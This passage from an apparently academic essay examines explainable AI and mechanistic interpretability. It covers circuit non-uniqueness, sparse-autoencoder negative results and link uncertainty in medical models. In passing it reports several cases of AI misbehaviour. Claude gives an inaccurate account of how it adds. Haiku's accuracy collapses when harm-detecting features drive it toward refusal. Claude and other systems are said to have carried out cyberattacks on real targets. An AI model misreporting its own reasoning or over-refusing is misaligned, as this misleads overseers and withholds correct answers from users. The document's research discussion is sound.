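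His argument from factivity is more general. He claims that nobody has direct access to a network's hidden layers, so nobody can verify the weights or know that a description of them is true. He supports this with the problem of model identifiability, which is that many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives an equivalent network. Páez concludes that it is impossible to tell which of the equivalent models produced the output.

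This argument is wrong about anyone who holds the weights. Anthropic's team had to read and change activations in Haiku's hidden layers to reverse the "ends in 6" features. Identifiability in Páez's sense concerns what the training data determine. The data may be compatible with millions of settings of the weights, but the file the company runs contains one of them, and an engineer can open it. The argument does hold for people outside the company who lack access to the weights, such as customers or auditors, because they cannot check whether a description of Haiku's hidden layers is true.

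### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even someone who knows every weight faces a different problem of identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of a mechanistic explanation single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to examine every subnetwork.

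Many researchers look for a circuit and then interpret it. Using this strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran each subnetwork on its own, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and looked for ways to assign each neuron a logic gate that fitted its activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 altogether.

Other researchers start from a candidate algorithm and search for it in the network. To test a match, they change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network and check that the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

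Larger networks had even more circuit interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

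These results also pose a problem for explanatory faithfulness. The interventions tested internal steps as well as final outputs, but the researcher chooses which neurons stand for which step, and several choices passed the tests. Even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that each model has a single ur-explanation, passing the tests would not show that anyone had found it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the gap in terms of causal inference. If changing a set of components changes the output, then intervening there is sufficient to shift the model's behaviour. This does not show that the components are necessary, or that no other set would do the same. The experiments leave a class of possible explanations that they cannot tell apart, though new kinds of experiment can narrow it further. In a pilot study of 186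 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They based this on verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers have since found rival circuits in language models, not just toy networks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the correct answer is Anna. They searched for a small subnetwork that could do this alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both got every sentence right.

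Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation, but their own results are a reason for some caution. When they removed the first subnetwork and ran everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although what remained included over nine tenths of the second. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes with a subnetwork that works well in isolation. Either way, a subnetwork's success in isolation is weak evidence about what the whole model does.

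Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, left the rest of the model in place. He used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. In three small language models, he selected 12 neurons per question and gave them the activations they had when the model was answering only the first step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, France, while changing 12 random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it as well for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Such pairs of subsets seemed to be rarer when the model was confident, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

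However, different circuits may perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and their method detected the difference. So some rival circuits may each capture part of the same mechanism.

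Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether this could explain disagreements between analysts. He ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and translated each circuit into the sort of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits, but 27.1% of pairs still differed when he removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size. The circuits' functions were also almost uncorrelated, which counts against the idea that the statements described the same mechanism in different words. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the inputs, while Mahale mainly varied the method,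 so both results could be right. His study covers one model and one task, and at equal sizes the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions but posit different things. Similarly, someone who wants to predict or control a model may be content with any circuit that works. Erasmus and colleagues could also accept many interpretations of one explanation, as long as each is true, even if incomplete. This excludes accepting two interpretations that attribute incompatible steps to the same computation, since at most one of them can be true.

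The full list of Haiku's weights has no such rivals, but nobody understands it, and rivals appear only once researchers replace it with something readable. For 36 + 59, the evidence is stronger than a match between outputs because the last-digit path failed separately from the rough-size path and the same features turned up in the *Polymer* citation. Any account without separate paths, such as carrying the 1, is therefore hard to defend. A different set of features could still divide the same paths into other steps.

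## Páez and Sullivan: understanding a model and understanding the world through it

If two circuits divide Haiku's addition into different steps, Erasmus and colleagues need to know whether both descriptions are true. Páez would first ask what someone can do with either description. He thinks XAI should aim at understanding, which is a state of a person, and should treat explanations as only one way to produce it. One of his reasons is that nobody can give a true explanation of a deep network, but this is wrong for anyone who has the weights. His other reason is that a doctor or parole officer who uses a model will never have a computer scientist's expertise, so the same explanation may not help both the user and the scientist.

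### Representations that are true enough

A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, which makes it easier for passengers to use, but it still has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. Páez borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin and calls such representations "true enough". People can rely on them because their errors are small or irrelevant to the purpose. A map that is true enough for a passenger may not be for an engineer digging a new tunnel.

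Páez thinks surrogate models can work in the same way. A surrogate should fit the original closely enough, come with a clear statement of where it breaks down, and be understandable to its intended users in the time they have. Researchers had largely neglected time. None of the methods in a 2018 survey came with an experiment on how long people needed to understand the explanation.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses a similar comparison to defend methods such as LIME. Critics call the explanations these methods produce rationalisations, because the simple model computes something quite different from the network and sometimes predicts a different output. Fleisher replies that idealised models in science also misrepresent their targets and still give people genuine understanding.

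By this standard, Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 looks better than it did under factivity. It is true enough for a shopkeeper who only wants to know what total to expect, at least when Haiku adds correctly. But it would lead an engineer who wanted to change how Haiku adds to look for a carried 1 that the traced paths do not contain.

### Understanding a decision, a model or only its function

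Páez distinguishes understanding why a model made a particular decision from understanding the model as a whole, which means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Philosophers usually treat understanding why as factive, so someone who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down. Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to deny that the engineer can understand the collapse.

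The two examples are less alike than he suggests. Newtonian physics is very nearly right about bridges, whereas the vandals had nothing to do with the fire. The bridge example shows that we can understand something through an approximately correct theory, but not that we can understand it while being wrong about its cause. A pruned attribution graph may be like the engineer's physics, but the carrying story, as an account of how Haiku reached 95, is more like blaming the vandals.

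Páez then argues that understanding a decision is a local form of understanding the model. His example of the warming planet centred on questions about what would have happened otherwise, and answering them well requires some knowledge of how the system works. A user who only varies the inputs and watches the outputs ends up generalising from a handful of cases.

He contrasts both with functional understanding, which concerns what a thing is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, but a functional explanation is that its owner wanted to wake at seven. People tend to prefer functional explanations and find them less demanding. Páez thinks that settling for them in XAI means giving up on explaining why a model does what it does. Patterns that held in past data may fail in new data, and past accuracy does not establish who is to blame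 for a harmful decision. He makes an exception for low-stakes uses, such as film recommendations.

On this point, mechanistic interpretability serves Páez's purpose better than the decision trees he recommends. A tree that imitates only a network's outputs doesn't show how the network's internal parts depend on one another, while a replacement model at least imitates the network's internal steps. In his later chapter, Páez describes the resemblance between surrogates and their targets as functional, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier complaint that functional understanding is not enough.

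### Measuring understanding by success

The later chapter also proposes that people understand a system to the extent that they can use what they know about it, for example to predict what a change would do, to repair the system or even to game it. This lets researchers measure understanding without guessing at what goes on in a person's head.

Several XAI methods did badly by this measure. Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who tested whether people could identify the factor behind a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Compared with no explanation, counterfactual explanations helped with neither task. Rules helped people identify the factor but not predict new advice, which is awkward for Páez because rule lists are among the surrogates he favours. In another study, heatmaps gave people very little help in predicting how a network would classify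 new images. Of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 included a study with users.

Tests of mechanistic interpretability also measure how useful its explanations are, but the users are nearly always AI researchers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), for example, describes an experiment with 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the errors to attention, the part of the computation that the addition graphs held fixed. Features that detect harm interacted with features for refusal and reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%.

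The researchers could repair the behaviour, so by Páez's measure they understood something about it. The repair is good evidence that the refusal feature matters, but weaker evidence for the route through attention, because suppressing the feature might also have worked if it had affected the answer another way. Anthropic asked readers to treat the findings as preliminary.

It is harder to show that a method from mechanistic interpretability beats a simpler one. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested their detectors on kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the network's raw activity did better than detectors built from a few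 readable features, which the team had expected to be less easily misled by accidental correlations. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a similar result across many datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

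These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders for detection, but they do not show that circuit explanations are false. They also reveal a weakness in Páez's measure. Someone with an excellent probe can detect harmful prompts without knowing how the model processes them, and so can succeed with only the functional understanding that Páez considers inadequate. Success is evidence of deeper understanding only if the task requires knowledge of the model's internal steps, as repairing a model sometimes does.

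### From complete explanations to useful ones

Both companies have since changed their aims. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that matter for AI safety and measures progress on test tasks that stand in for them. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if these fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, provided they eventually validate their work on a test task.

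Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a full understanding of networks' mechanisms as a long-term goal, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading it may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real targets, and investigators want to know what led to those actions. That is still a "how" question in Zednik's sense, so Anthropic has lowered its demand for completeness more than its interest in what happens inside the model.

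A forum post, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that a field cannot pursue both understanding and performance on test tasks, because performance is measurable and will displace understanding. The results on harmful prompts make this worry reasonable, since a team judged only on detection would have little reason to look beyond the probe. But understanding is sometimes useful in ways that no one designing a test task would have anticipated. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, attention components that continue repeated patterns, whose discovery helped researchers design better versions of a different kind of language model.

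### Schelling's checkerboard

Sullivan asks whether scientists can use a model to understand the world when they do not fully understand the model. Her first example is a model that is easy to understand. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without racist institutions. He placed two types of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other type, he moved it to the nearest free square, and he repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin stayed where it was if at least 30% of its neighbours were of its own type.

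This is a how-possibly explanation, because it identifies a possible cause of segregation. A how-actually explanation of a real city also needs evidence that such preferences affect where its residents move. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Social scientists provided limited evidence only many years after Schelling published his model.

By contrast, nobody needs to know the details of how the model is implemented. Coins work as well as a computer program, and the movements of any one coin are irrelevant to the explanation. Sullivan concludes that people can understand the phenomenon without knowing these details. But she adds that they could explain very little if they knew only that mixed boards went in and segregated boards came out. She also grants that opacity can prevent people from understanding the model itself, so her argument does not make mechanistic interpretability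 unnecessary for someone who wants to know how Haiku adds.

### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of moles as healthy or melanoma, a skin cancer. Its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Link uncertainty is low because doctors already know a mole's appearance is a good guide to whether it needs a biopsy. The network can therefore help them explain biopsy decisions to patients, though mainly to white patients, since the training images showed mostly white skin.

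Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York built Deep Patient, a model that predicts disease from medical records. They trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and examined its predictions for 76,214 of them, each with at least ten records from 1980 to 2013 and a new diagnosis in 2014. The model covered 78 medical problems and raised predictive accuracy by 15%. It shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from past records, but not why any patient develops it.

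The model did badly at predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected routine screening was the cause. If doctors test nearly everyone for diabetes, the frequency of tests does not distinguish the patients who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which are a proxy for disease.

In the third case, Wang and Kosinski (2018) trained a network on photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, it identified the gay person with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences both sexual orientation and facial appearance. But they acknowledged that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions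 of profile pictures. Sullivan adds that much of the existing evidence counts against the theory, so link uncertainty is very high in this case.

Sullivan argues that link uncertainty must explain why understanding differs across the three cases, since all three are equally opaque. The comparison shows that outside evidence matters, but not that opacity is harmless, because opacity may be one reason link uncertainty persists. Medical researchers can hardly test whether Deep Patient's patterns reflect the causes of disease until they know what the patterns are. Sullivan partly accepts this when she recommends heatmaps for catching networks that rely on the wrong part of an image.

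### What a circuit can add

Suppose researchers traced one of Deep Patient's predictions to a feature that responds to the number of tests a doctor has ordered, and found that suppressing the feature lowered the predicted risk. The circuit would correctly show that the network relies on doctors' suspicions, as reflected in the tests they order, but it would not show that tests cause disease. Knowing about this reliance would be useful before a hospital used the network on patients whom no doctor had yet examined.

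If the feature instead responded to a combination of blood values that nobody had associated with schizophrenia, the link would be a new hypothesis. Testing it would take evidence from outside the model, such as the clinical trials and long-term patient studies Sullivan mentions. More tracing could only confirm that the network uses those values.

Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* discusses a network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die and classified those with asthma as low risk. Patients with asthma were low risk only because of how hospitals already treated them. A doctor who used the prediction to decide on treatment might have withheld the care that kept these patients alive. Tracing could have revealed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but only someone who knew about the hospitals' practice could have explained why.

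Circuits may not be the easiest way to find such proxies. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also covers the search for accidental correlations and poor-quality data. Simple methods achieved results similar to those of sparse autoencoders, which had seemed promising for both tasks.

### What kind of link is missing

Sullivan wrote about the pneumonia network in reply to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, who divide link uncertainty into two problems. A model may lack evidence connecting it to its target, or its data may represent the wrong target. The pneumonia network had the second problem because its data described patients' risk under existing treatment, while doctors wanted to know the risk without it. Sullivan largely welcomes the distinction.

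Sullivan rejects their further suggestion that what people understand through machine learning is how features in the data relate to one another. On that view, it is a mistake to expect a model to explain why a feature is predictive. She agrees that a model cannot do this alone, but she thinks scientists study relationships in data to understand something else, such as a disease. The model suggests an explanation, which outside evidence then has to support.

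Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, challenges the comparison with Schelling. Unlike his checkerboard, a machine-learning model is based on observations from the start. Jensen therefore argues that what scientists lack is knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the correlations the model has found, and calls this "mechanism uncertainty". She compares these models to phenomenological models, which capture regularities without explaining what produces them, and thinks Sullivan overstates how much they explain. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make a similar comparison and argue that building such models depends little on theory from the field in question. Deep Patient only partly fits this description, because its developers used medical knowledge to decide which diseases to include. They left out HIV, for instance, because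 it depends so much on behaviour.

Jensen's description fits the examples better than Sullivan's does. The differences between the dating photographs were real, and so was the survival of the asthma patients, but how they came about needed explaining. The relevant mechanism is also in the world, such as a hospital's treatment of asthma. Mechanistic interpretability finds mechanisms in networks, so even if it succeeded completely, it would not reduce the uncertainty Jensen describes.

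Fleisher uses Sullivan's term "link uncertainty" more broadly, to mean not knowing which aspects of the world a network's components track. Labelled features could help reduce this uncertainty. The idea also extends to the link between a replacement model and the original network, although Sullivan does not apply it there. An attribution graph alone gives a how-possibly explanation of the answer 95, and the interventions in Haiku itself begin to turn it into a how-actually explanation.

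Readable features are not enough to establish this link. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The figure does not transfer directly to Haiku, because its replacement model used transcoders and nobody knows its true features, but it makes interventions in the original network more important. For 36 + 59, this link is the only one in doubt, since we already know how addition works. Anyone who traced Deep Patient with a replacement model would need evidence that the circuit matches the network, and separate evidence that the network's patterns reflect the causes of disease.
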